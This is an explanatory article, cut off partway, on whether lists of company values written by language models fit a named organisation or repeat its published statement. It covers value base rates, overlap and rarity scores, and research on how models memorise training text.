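# Recall of published value statements in value lists generated by language models

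## Value lists written by language models, and the claim that they fit one organisation

Organisations often publish a value statement on their website, in their code of conduct or on their recruitment pages. The statement usually lists a few values, such as "integrity" or "respect", with a sentence explaining each. Large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and write text on request, can produce similar lists. When a user asks a model what a particular company values, the generated value list may read as if someone had written it for that company alone.

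A value list written by a language model can fit a company for several reasons. The model may repeat the company's published statement from its training data, which is recall. It may infer likely values from the company's sector, size or country, without recalling the statement. It may also give nearly the same list for every organisation, in wording broad enough to suit them all. Readers usually want to know which values people inside the organisation say guide their work. A recalled list can accurately reproduce the company's website without providing this information.

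### Why developers want value lists

Companies use language models to write software, answer customers and help employees, and they want the models to follow company policy. This is harder to ensure than with rule-based software, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. In *PROTECT*, a paper from Microsoft, Mittal, Hari Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025) propose a list of organisational values as part of the solution. Developers can put the list in the prompt (the instructions a model reads before it answers), build training examples around it, or use it to mark the model's answers in a compliance test. An expert could write the list by hand, but Mittal and colleagues argue that this takes time, may leave gaps and introduces the expert's own biases.

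Models do fail compliance tests. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 companies, each with its own policies on what a chatbot should provide or withhold. They sent nine models requests that involved several policies at once, and the models mishandled 33.1% of them. The policies were explicit rules rather than value words, but the marking still depends, as it would with values, on whose standards the tester applies.

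According to *Whose Alignment?* (2026), organisations express their values in how they weigh considerations when making decisions, and these weightings differ systematically between organisations, between fields and over time. A company that hands decisions to a model assumes that it can convey its own weightings to the model. A list of virtues that everyone endorses is of little use for this because it doesn't reflect the company's own priorities, so it matters whether a generated list is specific to one organisation.

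### How PROTECT generates its values

PROTECT is a useful example because it describes each stage of the work. It started with value systems that psychologists had devised for individual people, including Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and Milton Rokeach's list of life goals and preferred ways of behaving. It added the value systems behind two AI safety datasets, BeaverTails and SafetyBench. It then gave each system to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked for a corresponding set of values for employees, each with a name and a definition.

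They also gave GPT-4 a single prompt containing the configurable policy settings in Microsoft Purview, a product for managing and protecting company data, and asked for values that fitted those settings. In another request they supplied neither a value system nor a policy, so GPT-4 could draw only on its training.

The three sources produced many overlapping values, so the researchers merged them. They used a program called FastText to turn each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and calculated the distance between every pair of definitions. A clustering procedure then started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly made the merger that added least to the variation within groups. The researchers used two statistics to choose the number of groups. One compares how close a definition is to its own group and to the other groups, and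 the other compares the tightness of the groups with the tightness expected under a reference distribution. Both gave 21 groups. GPT-4 then wrote a single name and definition for each group, based on the definitions in it.

Six of the resulting values concern honesty, rules and the handling of information: integrity, transparency, accountability, compliance, confidentiality and privacy. Respect, empathy, teamwork, communication and leadership describe how people deal with one another. Adaptability, flexibility, innovation, resourcefulness, proactivity, resilience and calmness concern change and pressure, and the remaining three are competence, diligence and reliability. Many of the definitions emphasise security. Leadership includes driving "adherence to security protocols", and calmness is crucial for "managing security compliance". This emphasis follows the researchers' request for a focus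 on company security policies. Such a request can make a list look distinctive even when it isn't based on any organisation. No firm's value statement went into this one, but someone who didn't know its history might guess that it belonged to a firm with a strong interest in data protection.

Mittal and colleagues used the values to build 15,000 training scenarios and 3,200 test scenarios, each with one response that complies with the values and one that does not. In one scenario, a human resources employee gets an email from an unidentified internal address asking for an executive's contact details. The compliant response is to decline until someone has verified the request, while the other is to give out the executive's office floor and telephone number.

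### The validation survey

To check the list, the researchers surveyed managers and leaders responsible for organisational values. Of those who answered, 93% considered all the values important, 93% considered the list complete, and 86% found no redundancy. Some respondents suggested merging adaptability with flexibility, or distinguishing privacy more clearly from confidentiality. At least one respondent considered empathy unnecessary, and some said gratitude was missing.

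The paper's text does not give the number of respondents. The smallest group that could produce both percentages is fourteen people, since thirteen of fourteen is 93% and twelve of fourteen is 86%. Larger groups could also produce them, but the figures may come from very few people.

Even a large survey of this kind would not have shown that the list was specific to one organisation, because a list can be complete and important for every organisation. If managers at a hospital and a bank both call the same list complete, their agreement suggests that it is general. The researchers would have needed a test that a general list could fail, such as asking managers to pick out their own organisation's list from several.

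The values in PROTECT are meant for organisations in general, not for one in particular. Its abstract calls them "tailored to organizational contexts", but this means organisations as opposed to private individuals. The appendix prints two prompts for generating values, and both end by requesting a general taxonomy that suits any organisation. It does not include the prompt for the request that relied on GPT-4's own knowledge. GPT-4 very probably met many corporate value statements in training, and these may have influenced its answers, but neither printed prompt names an organisation whose statement it could have repeated. PROTECT is therefore an example of how people generate value lists, but not a proven case of recall.

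Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, reused the list's 21 values to steer three small models in workplace scenarios. They added one vector, a fixed set of numbers, to each model's internal activations. When they used the simplest method to build a separate vector for each value, the vectors were nearly identical, which suggests that they carried a general signal of compliance and little information about the individual values.

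### Starting from the organisation's own document

A company that wants a model to follow its values can also supply a document that states them. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) did this at IBM in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, using the company's public business conduct guidelines, 46 pages on topics such as conflicts of interest, discrimination and harassment. They split the document into 78 chunks and had a larger "teacher" model write questions about the values in each chunk. The teacher then answered each question, with instructions to use the passage "and no prior knowledge". For chunks that contained clear values, it also wrote questions with two answers, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. This produced about 123,000 question-and-answer samples and 164,000 samples with paired answers. The researchers used both sets to train a smaller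 model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Padhi and colleagues had another model judge the results in pairwise comparisons because they considered a study with human raters infeasible. The model trained on both kinds of sample won 61.5% of its comparisons on average. A model trained only on the raw text of the guidelines, and given a relevant passage with each question, won 52.4%. Giving the first model a passage as well lowered its win rate to 39.0%. The researchers suspected that information in the prompt conflicted with information stored in the model's weights, but they left the question open.

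The models are old by the standards of 2026, but the design is still a useful contrast because the specific content comes from a known source. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge does not guarantee that the teacher model did so, and the guidelines are public, so they may well have been in its training data. This hardly matters for IBM's purpose, because the content would come from the same document whether the model used its memory or the passage.

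Supplying the information does not always produce a close match, though. *Whose Alignment?* compares the weight that models and organisations give to different considerations. In one of its cases, making the organisation's knowledge explicit substantially improved the match for models that had matched poorly at first. In another, it did not reliably help, partly because the models were slow to change the weight they gave to protected attributes.

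Using a document also limits what anyone can learn from the exercise. The IBM procedure trains a model on what IBM has chosen to write down. A user who gives a model only a company's name often hopes to learn more than the company has written about itself, but for that the model must have learned about the company from other sources.

### Discriminant validity

Psychologists have long worried that a test may not measure what it appears to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, separated two requirements for a good measure. Convergent validity is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different things give different results. They pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests it was meant to differ from.

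Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its makers intended it to measure something other than general mental alertness, but its sense-of-humour section correlated 0.48 with the comprehension section of a mental alertness test, and only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other sections of the social intelligence test itself. These correlations gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait, even though people's scores varied and the test had a plausible name.

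The same objection applies to value lists. If a model's lists for a hospital and a bank resemble each other as closely as two of its lists for the same hospital, the lists do not distinguish between the organisations. If the lists differ only where the two organisations' websites differ, they reflect only what is on the websites, which anyone can read directly.

Campbell and Fiske also held that agreement supports validity only to the extent that the methods are independent. When two methods are nearly the same, their agreement shows reliability, meaning that the result repeats. This limits the most obvious check on a generated value list, which is to compare it with the organisation's published statement. If the model took its words from that statement, even a perfect match is no evidence of the values held.

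They also pointed out that the form of a test always affects the scores, alongside the trait the test is supposed to measure. The security slant in the PROTECT definitions is a similar effect in a value list. It came from the wording of the request, and the same prompt would presumably produce it in a list for a bakery.

### From a list to a claim about an organisation

Anyone who treats a generated list as a finding about a named organisation relies on a chain of claims, usually without spelling it out:

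1. The lists that a model writes for different organisations differ.
2. They differ because the model has information about each organisation beyond its published value statement.
3. That information tracks the values held in the organisation.

If all of this is true, the list is valid for that organisation.

Differences between value lists on their own are weak evidence that each list fits one organisation. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), models rated statements about ethics and social responsibility, either without a role or in the role of an organisation with one of four types of culture. The ratings were fairly uniform without a role but differed widely with one, and the effect of the culture type was statistically significant on all three scales. These differences came from a label in the prompt. A company's name could have a similar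 effect by suggesting a type of company, even if the model knew nothing about that particular company.

Recall undermines the claim that the model has information beyond the published statement. A model that only repeated what companies publish would produce lists that varied between companies exactly as much as the published statements do. Employees would recognise the list for their own company, and a researcher who scored the lists against company websites would report high accuracy. A model with deep knowledge of how each company works might produce the same observations, so we cannot use them to determine which kind of model we have.

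A model may have memorised a company's published statement and also absorbed news reports, court records and employees' reviews, and its list may draw on all of them. But if the published statement is enough to explain the list, the list is not evidence that the model has learned anything more about the company. Even if it has, someone would still have to show that the further information matches the values the company holds, since press coverage can mislead, just as a recruitment page can.

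How much recall matters depends on what the list is for. A compliance officer who wants a chatbot to follow the company's published code may find recall good enough, although pasting the code into the prompt is safer because it ensures the current wording. Recall is a serious problem for a researcher or job applicant who wants to know what working at the company is like, because published values can differ from employees' accounts.

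People who give psychological tests to language models face a similar difficulty. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, warn that a model that met the test items in training may reproduce memorised patterns, making its scores a weaker measure of its real tendencies. To avoid this, researchers reword old items or write new ones, but they rarely check whether the new items still cover what the test is supposed to measure. The parallel is imperfect because those studies test the model itself, whereas a value list uses the model to measure an organisation.

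No published study appears to test directly for recall in value lists written for named organisations. The available evidence comes from related research on corporate culture, research on what language models memorise, and finance studies that hide company names. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) is one such finance study, in which commercial models could often identify the company described in a masked news text.

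## How to measure whether a value list is specific to one organisation

A value list is specific to an organisation only if it fits that organisation better than it fits others. "Integrity" and "respect" may describe a company accurately, but they do little to distinguish it if most companies claim them too. Before scoring a list, we therefore need the base rate of each value, the share of organisations whose published statement contains it. Several studies have counted values in published statements, and although none scored lists written by language models, their counts provide a baseline for doing so.

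### How common each value is

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* covers nearly 700 large companies, of which more than 80% published official values on their websites. Of the companies with a statement, 65% listed integrity, 53% collaboration, 48% customer focus and 35% respect. No other value appeared in more than a third of the statements. (The researchers also compared the statements with employee reviews and found no correlation, a result that bears on the values held.)

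These figures support the common complaint that value statements all sound alike. McKesson, a pharmaceutical supplier, lists integrity, customer-first, excellence, respect and accountability, and the researchers remarked that an airline, a grocery store or a bank could use the same list. However, they found 62 distinct values that at least 1% of the companies named. Many of these appeared in fewer than 10% of statements, and none appeared in all of them. Companies listed seven values on average, counting values combined in a single item separately, so a typical statement could include both common and rare values.

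Sector explains some of the variation. All the construction and engineering companies and all the health care services companies listed integrity, but fewer than 20% of internet companies did. However, an older study, *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), examined the websites of the large American firms in the S&P 500 and found construction firms 31 percentage points less likely than manufacturers to advertise integrity. The studies were about a decade apart and used different samples, industry groupings and counting rules, so both findings may be right for their own data. Still, their disagreement is a reason not to treat any one sector figure as fixed.

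Companies in the same sector can also publish quite different values, so a model could in principle write a list that fits one company and not its competitors. Guiso and colleagues found that industry, size, location and research spending together accounted for only a small part of the differences in the values companies advertised. Jonsen, Galunic and colleagues (2015) tracked 32 values across Fortune 100 companies in *Evaluating espoused values*. *Does Articulating Your Corporate Values Matter?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports no enormous difference between industries across those values.

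### Overlap between two lists

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of values that two lists share by the number of different values in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they contain the same values. Suppose a model lists McKesson's values as integrity, customer focus, respect, innovation and teamwork. If we treat "customer focus" and "customer-first" as the same value, the model's list and McKesson's published list share three of seven distinct values, which gives 0.43.

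A model could get a similar score without knowing anything about McKesson. If it gave the four commonest values for every company, it would get two of them right on average, because 0.65 + 0.53 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 2.01. To correct for this, we can subtract the list's average overlap with other organisations' statements:

Overlap advantage = J(Gᵢ, Pᵢ) − average of J(Gᵢ, Pⱼ) over all other organisations j

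Here Gᵢ is the list generated for organisation i, and Pᵢ is that organisation's published value statement. A model that gave every organisation the same list would have an average advantage of zero across all organisations, even if that list looked plausible for each one.

### Rarity

The Jaccard index gives a shared "integrity" as much credit as a shared value that almost nobody else names. A rarity score gives more credit to uncommon values:

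R(L) = Σ −log₂ p(v), summed over the values v in list L

In this formula, p(v) is the base rate of the value, and the result is in bits. A value that half of all companies name scores 1 bit, a value that a quarter name scores 2, and each further halving of the base rate adds 1 more.

With the MIT Sloan Management Review figures, integrity scores about 0.6 bits, collaboration 0.9, customer focus 1.1 and respect 1.5. A list of all four scores 4.1 bits, so about one company in 17 would name all four if companies chose their values independently. A list with integrity and two values that each have a base rate of 2% scores 11.9 bits, because the rare values score 5.6 bits each. Under the same assumption, only about one company in 3,800 would name all three. Singling out one company among 500 takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500 is 8.97), so only the three-value list has enough information to do that.

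Companies do not choose their values independently. A company that lists integrity may be more likely to list honesty too, so honesty would add less evidence that the list is specific to that company than its base rate suggests. Guiso and colleagues used such links to build their categories. They found that companies explained integrity with the word "ethics" more often than with any other. Scoring each value by its base rate among companies that already name the others is more exact, but too few companies share rare combinations to estimate those rates. Adding the separate scores is a reasonable approximation, although it overstates the rarity of lists full of near-synonyms.

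The sum also grows with the length of the list, so the prompt should fix the number of values. A generated value that appears in none of the sampled statements has a base rate of zero, which makes the score infinite. A common remedy is to add one to the count of every value. In a sample of 500 statements, an unseen value then adds about 9 bits to the score.

A list of rare values can still be inaccurate. For example, a model could score well by attributing punctuality to a bank that does not list it as a value. When comparing a generated list with a published statement, only values that appear in both should add bits to the score.

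### Matching accuracy

A third approach is to ask a judge to work out which organisation a list belongs to. The judge sees one list, with the organisation's name removed, and k candidate organisations:

Matching accuracy = lists assigned to the right organisation / all lists judged

A judge who guesses among k candidates will be right 1/k of the time, which is 10% with ten candidates. A list that suits every employer, such as the one in PROTECT, would give the judge no way to do better. With ten candidates, a guessing judge would get at least 10 out of 50 lists right about 2.5% of the time and at least 8 right about 12% of the time, so a score of 8 is much less convincing than a score of 10.

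How hard the test is depends largely on the candidates. A word about patients may be enough to tell a hospital's list from those of nine banks, but telling it from the lists of nine other hospitals requires something about that particular hospital. Recall can raise the score whether the judge works from published statements or is an employee, who may recognise a phrase from the staff handbook.

### Choosing the base rates

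The rarity score changes when we take base rates from the organisation's own sector. Integrity adds 0 bits for a construction and engineering firm in the MIT Sloan Management Review sample, because every such firm lists it, and at least 2.3 bits for an internet company. If we keep the overall rates for collaboration, customer focus and respect, the four-value list drops from 4.1 bits to 3.5 for the construction firm and rises to at least 5.8 for the internet company. The list with two rare values drops from 11.9 bits to 11.3 for the construction firm and rises to at least 13.6 for the internet company.

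Sector rates help remove what a model could infer from the sector alone. Suppose that 10% of all companies list safety but 80% of construction firms do. A model that correctly lists safety for a construction firm scores 3.3 bits against the overall rate but only 0.3 against the sector rate. The 3-bit difference reflects knowledge of construction rather than of the firm. Harvard Business Review's *Ban These 5 Words From Your Corporate Values Statement* (2018) similarly distinguishes category values, which every company in a business must adopt, from core values, which set one company apart. In its example, a fast-food chain claims to value speed, but its competitors could claim the same.

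Sector rates are imprecise because the samples are small. For part of its analysis, the MIT Sloan Management Review study divided more than 500 companies among 33 industries, or roughly 15 companies each. If all 15 companies in a sector list integrity, the true rate could be as low as about 82%. Rare values are even harder to measure, since a value with a true rate of 2% has a 74% chance of appearing in none of the 15 statements. A sensible compromise is to average the sector rate with the overall rate, giving the sector rate more weight where the sector has more companies.

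How common a value is also depends on country and date. *Values Most Valued* (2022), by the communications consultancy H/Advisors, covers the values in the annual reports of 455 large listed companies in 19 markets. Ethics and integrity was the leading category in Brazil, Japan, Britain and the United States, but relatively few companies in Germany, Switzerland, Austria or the Netherlands mentioned it. The share of companies that mentioned sustainability and the environment rose from about 25% to 34% in a year, partly because 55 of the companies were new to the sample. Even so, a rarity score should use base rates from about the same time as the statement.

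The rules for counting values have a still larger effect. Guiso and colleagues found the word "integrity" in almost 52% of cases, but when they merged it with nine related terms, including trust, fairness and transparency, the category covered 70% of the S&P 500. In 2004 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the Aspen Institute surveyed senior executives at 365 companies in 30 countries instead of reading the companies' statements. Among companies with a written statement, 90% said that it specified ethical conduct. Sudhaman (2015) reports a much lower figure from Maitland, another consultancy, which found that only 35 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large British firms, claimed integrity as a core value.

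| Source | What counts | Share of companies | Worth in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen Hamilton and the Aspen Institute | Ethical conduct, as reported by executives | 90% | 0.2 |
| Guiso and colleagues | Integrity or any of nine related terms | 70% | 0.5 |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Integrity as a coded value | 65% | 0.6 |
| Guiso and colleagues | The word "integrity" | 52% | 0.9 |
| H/Advisors | Ethics and integrity as a category | 43% | 1.2 |
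| Sudhaman | Integrity as a core value | 35% | 1.5 |
| H/Advisors | The word "integrity" and its variants | 32% | 1.6 |

The samples and denominators differ. The 70% in the table is a share of all S&P 500 companies, including those with no value statement. Since 85% of S&P 500 companies had a statement, the rate among those companies is about 82%. Scores based on different base rates are therefore not comparable, and a rarity score should be published with the rates and counting rules behind it.

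### Specific wording and specific content

A value can be more distinctive in its wording than in its meaning. If 1% of companies used the phrase "customer obsession", the wording would be worth 6.6 bits. But a researcher who sorts values by meaning would probably file it under "customer focus", which is worth only 1.1 bits because nearly half of all companies share that value.

According to Sudhaman, three of the four core values of Pearson, the education company (bravery, imagination and decency), appeared in no other FTSE 100 company's list. Each word therefore had a base rate of 1% in that group, and together they gave 19.9 bits. The total falls to 5.1 bits if we sort the words into H/Advisors' categories. Bravery goes under courage and determination, which 13.6% of companies mentioned. Imagination fits best under creativity and innovation (50.1%), and decency under ethics and integrity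 (43.1%). The comparison is rough because the two sets of companies differ, but most of the apparent specificity clearly came from the choice of words.

Scoring generated lists by their wording favours a model that copies an organisation's published words over one that infers its values. A model that had memorised Pearson's three words would score 19.9 bits, and any judge could easily match its list to Pearson. A model that had inferred Pearson's values and wrote "courage, creativity and ethics" would score about a quarter as much. Overlap has the same weakness, since exact word matching would give the first list full credit and the second none.

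Researchers can reduce this problem by coding every value to a common scheme before scoring. In *Mapping Espoused Organizational Values*, Bourne, Jenkins and Parry (2017) built such a scheme from organisations' own value statements. They collected 3,112 value items from the websites of 554 British and American organisations, including charities and local governments. Three coders independently labelled each item, so that "one team", "working together" and "act as a global team" all became "teamwork". Their agreement was 0.85 in the first round, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. The final scheme had 85 labels.

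There is no correct number of labels. Guiso and colleagues used nine categories and H/Advisors used 22, while *Espoused Values of the "Fortune 100 Best Companies to Work For"* (Dominick, Iordanoglou and colleagues, 2021) reports 24 values in the statements of 62 companies. Broad categories raise the base rates and make organisations look alike. For example, Guiso and colleagues grouped excellence, passion, growth and efficiency with innovation, and 80% of the S&P 500 had a value in that category. With very narrow categories, the scores start to measure wording again. Reporting results under two or three schemes is safer than relying on one.

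Coding removes the credit for copied phrasing, but it can't detect recall. If a company publishes a rare value in plain words, a model can repeat that value and still get full credit for it after coding.

### What coding loses

Some slogans have a precise meaning inside the organisation. The consulting firm McKinsey uses the phrase "obligation to dissent", which on a natural reading requires a junior consultant to speak up when a senior colleague is wrong. A coder might file it under openness, alongside statements that only promise friendly communication. McKinsey also tells its staff to "follow the top management approach", which, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, means thinking about an issue for the client's whole organisation instead of one division. Most schemes would code this as customer focus, which omits the requirement to consider the whole organisation.

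The same study compares McKinsey with Alaska Airlines. Both emphasise customer service, so a coder would give them the same label, but they expect different behaviour. Alaska Airlines asks front-line employees to "engage with kindness" and "offer assistance", while McKinsey asks its staff to build the client's own capabilities. Bourne and colleagues coded only the headline values, not the explanations beneath them, because some organisations gave long explanations and others gave none. This made the items comparable but discarded much of the text where companies describe the behaviour they expect.

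Harvard Business Review favours distinctive wording. It praises the shoe retailer Zappos for its value "deliver WOW Through Service" because employees and customers know to expect service that goes beyond the usual. MIT Sloan Management Review, however, argues that adding an adjective such as "relentless" makes a value neither more distinctive nor easier to act on. It also questions whether the financial company Discover would have chosen "volunteerism" if its values did not have to spell its name. That value would get a high rarity score, even though Discover may have chosen it mainly because it starts with V.

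We can keep the useful part of a slogan by coding it twice, once for the value and once for any rule of behaviour it contains. For the second step, we can use a question from Harvard Business Review and ask whether any company would choose the opposite. Some start-ups hold that "done is better than perfect", while other companies insist on polish, so either position rules something out. Hardly any company, however, would choose dishonesty over integrity. If a generated list contains a rule that passes this test and fits the organisation, the list has specific content even when its coded values are ordinary, though it may still be a copy.

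### Repeated lists and reworded prompts

A model's answers vary each time it is prompted, so if it lists innovation for a hospital and resilience for a bank, the difference may be due only to chance. Researchers can account for this by collecting several lists for each organisation, using differently worded versions of the same request, such as "What does this company value?" and "List the core values of this company."

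With 40 organisations and five wordings, this gives 200 lists. Every organisation should get every wording, since otherwise a difference between prompts could pass for a difference between organisations. We then compare two averages:

W = average overlap between lists for the same organisation, from different wordings

B = average overlap between lists for different organisations, from different wordings

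The lists are specific to their organisations only if W is clearly larger than B. If W is 0.55, the organisation's name made almost no difference if B is 0.53, and a large difference if B is 0.25. To test whether chance could explain the gap between W and B, we can shuffle the organisation labels among lists produced by the same wording, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times.

Related research suggests that this check is necessary. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether surveys can reliably measure the cultural values that language models express. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation. They listed the answer options from strongest to weakest or the reverse, and had the model reply with either the number or the text of an option. These changes often shifted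 a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of human answers between the 15 countries in the data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. They told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, roles that they thought should not affect opinions of a letter's quality. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. In another experiment, they asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. It showed preferences when it had to pick a side, but always answered "no preference" when that was an option. A prompt that asks for the five values that "set this company apart" could have a similar effect, because the model has to produce differences even if it has no information about any.

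This evidence is indirect because Khan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about countries, not free lists about organisations, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They also say that their results do not make such evaluations invalid in every case. For most experiments, they set the models to give the least random output and averaged three runs. The form of the question still affected the results, and repeating an identical prompt would not have revealed this.

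Using a language model to code the lists adds further noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which includes corporate culture among its text variables, language models scored the same company earnings calls and differed by an average of 0.62 on a standardised scale. Their written justifications had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18. A second coder should label at least a sample of the lists. Neither coder should see the organisation's name, because a coder who knows that a list is meant for a bank may read "responsibility" as financial prudence.

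A recalled list can easily pass the repeat check. A model that has memorised McKesson's statement may give the same five values for every wording of the prompt, so W would be close to 1 while B stayed low. A model that drew on a mix of news reports and employee reviews might be less consistent and score worse.

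## How a model arrives at an organisation's published values

Suppose a regional building firm publishes four values: safety, integrity, craftsmanship and thrift. A language model asked for the firm's values answers "thrift, safety, integrity and boldness". Few companies list thrift, so the model probably recalled it from the firm's statement. It could have inferred safety from the firm's trade. Integrity may come from its generic default, the list it gives for almost any organisation. Boldness is an invention, a plausible value with no basis in the statement or anything else about the firm.

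Three of the four values are correct, but only thrift is good evidence of recall. The sources can overlap, since a model that has memorised the firm's commitment to safety might also list "safety" for any builder. The prompt can add to the mixture of sources, because a model that is asked for five values but recalls only two has to get the other three from somewhere else.

Invented values can be harder to spot than default ones. A default value recurs across organisations, so comparing lists reveals it. An invented value may appear for only one organisation, which makes the list look specific, and it will sometimes match the published statement by chance.

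### How training ties a statement to a name

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. If the text reads "McKesson's values are integrity, customer-first, excellence", the adjustment makes those words more likely after that name. A large company's statement may appear on its website, in annual reports, in job advertisements and in news articles, and each copy strengthens this effect. A statement that appears only once among billions of pages has much less effect.

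Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, studied how language models memorise facts about real companies. Their main source was a table with ten million rows and 22 fields, such as a company's founding date, legal representative and registered capital. They trained small models, mostly from scratch, to produce the right entry from a company's name and a field. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately. When one type of fact appeared more often than another, the models memorised more of the frequent type and less of the rare one.

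Later training could also erase earlier facts. A model trained only on who wrote which books got 76.1% of those facts right, but a model then trained on the longitudes of companies got none of the book facts right. A value statement that appears rarely, and only early in training, could disappear in the same way.

Learning to name a company's legal representative did not help the models learn to name the company from the representative. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts, so a model that can list a company's values may be unable to name the company from that list.

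### Facts a model can guess and facts it must memorise

Lu and colleagues also tested their models on companies they had left out of training. The models still got some facts right, because a company's name often contains clues. A region in the name helped a model predict the company's longitude. The words "fruit shop" suggested a registered capital of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and "investment company" suggested 10 million to a billion. Where the name contained few clues, the models had to memorise the facts one by one.

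The models memorised more when they learned correlated facts about a company together, such as its type and its type code, than when they learned either fact alone. Pairs of unrelated facts interfered with each other. The kinds of fact that the models memorised most easily were also the ones they guessed best for unseen companies.

If value lists behave similarly, the values that a model recalls best will often be those it could have guessed. A model that predicts safety for any builder needs to memorise little to list it for a particular one. Nothing about an education company suggests "decency", one of Pearson's published values, so a model would have to learn it from text about Pearson. Correct common values are therefore poor evidence of recall, and models are likely to miss distinctive values unless those appeared often in the training data.

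The largest of these models had half a billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by current standards, and the models trained on bare facts in a fixed sentence pattern instead of ordinary text. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 35 passes how many copies of a value statement a commercial model needs.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

A model can memorise a fact without memorising the words that expressed it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, treat memorising facts and memorising text as separate processes and note that researchers understand the first much less well. Both count as recall in a value list. A model might copy "decency" from Pearson's website, or it might write "treating people decently" because it has learned what Pearson claims to value. Most research on memorisation counts only exact copies, so it would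 miss the paraphrase.

Exact copies do not all have the same explanation either. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined passages that the Pythia models, a family with public training data, had memorised. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then sorted the passages with simple rules:

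- Recited passages had at least six duplicates in the training data. Those in ordinary language were largely web page boilerplate, religious texts and legal text such as software licences.
- Reconstructed passages followed a pattern, either repeating a short sequence or counting upwards. A model can complete such a passage even if it never met it in training.
- Recollected passages were all the rest, which the model reproduced although they were neither highly duplicated nor patterned.

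Recited passages were the majority in every model. The share of recollected passages rose from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion), so rare text made up a larger share of what the larger models reproduced.

A model could recite a full value statement, with its explanatory sentences, if the company repeats it on many pages. It would have to recollect a small charity's unusual statement that appears on a single page. It can get a short list of common words right by reconstruction alone, if we extend that term beyond the repetitions and counting sequences that the rules cover. "Our values are integrity, respect and" has only a few likely endings, and a model that has read thousands of value statements can supply one without having read the company's own. Prashanth and colleagues say that other predictable patterns may also allow reconstruction.

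In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether these categories correspond to different processes inside the models. They trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from a model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model links each token to earlier ones. They scored each set of categories by its worst-performing category, on a scale where 100% means no errors. The original categories scored 64.7%, mainly because the networks often confused recollected passages with the others.

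A simpler division, which scored 89.0%, separates passages that the model did not memorise, those it could largely guess from their beginning, and those it recalled. "Guessed" is broader than "reconstructed" and covers passages whose beginning determines roughly half of what follows. Dentan and colleagues concluded that recollection is not a distinct process and that memorisation after only a few exposures may be an illusion. In their view, a model memorises a passage only if it is duplicated, but a thousand copies produce the same kind of memory as fifty.

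If they are right, a model is unlikely to reproduce the charity's statement word for word from one page. An apparent case would more probably come from unnoticed copies or from wording the model could guess. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found both explanations in a retraining experiment. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected the 50-token passages each model could complete exactly, deleted those passages from the data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

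The passages that the model could still reproduce after the first deletion had near-duplicates elsewhere in the training data. Those it could still reproduce after the strictest deletion were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Near-duplicates of a values statement arise whenever the company edits a sentence or a recruitment site shortens the text. A model could therefore reproduce the statement even if the company kept its own values page out of the training data.

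All three studies of exact copying used passages of at least 50 tokens, but a list of five values may have only 10 or 15, and short matches occur easily by chance. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which a model had to complete texts from inside and outside its training data. With 10-token endings, the model got the outside texts right about 24% as often as the training texts. With 50-token endings, it got 0.02% of the outside texts right, against 0.74% of the training texts. Reproducing a company's explanatory sentences word for word is therefore much stronger evidence of recall than reproducing only the value words.

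### How often models copy in ordinary use

The experiments above prompt a model with the beginning of a text that it may have memorised, but someone who asks for a company's values normally doesn't quote any of their text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much models copy from their training data when users make ordinary requests. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models of that year 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing short stories, tutorials, encyclopedia articles and film reviews.

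The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text instead. For each character of an answer, they found the longest string around it that also appeared in the web text, and subtracted any part the model could have copied from the prompt. The overlap rate is the share of characters in a matching string of at least 50 characters.

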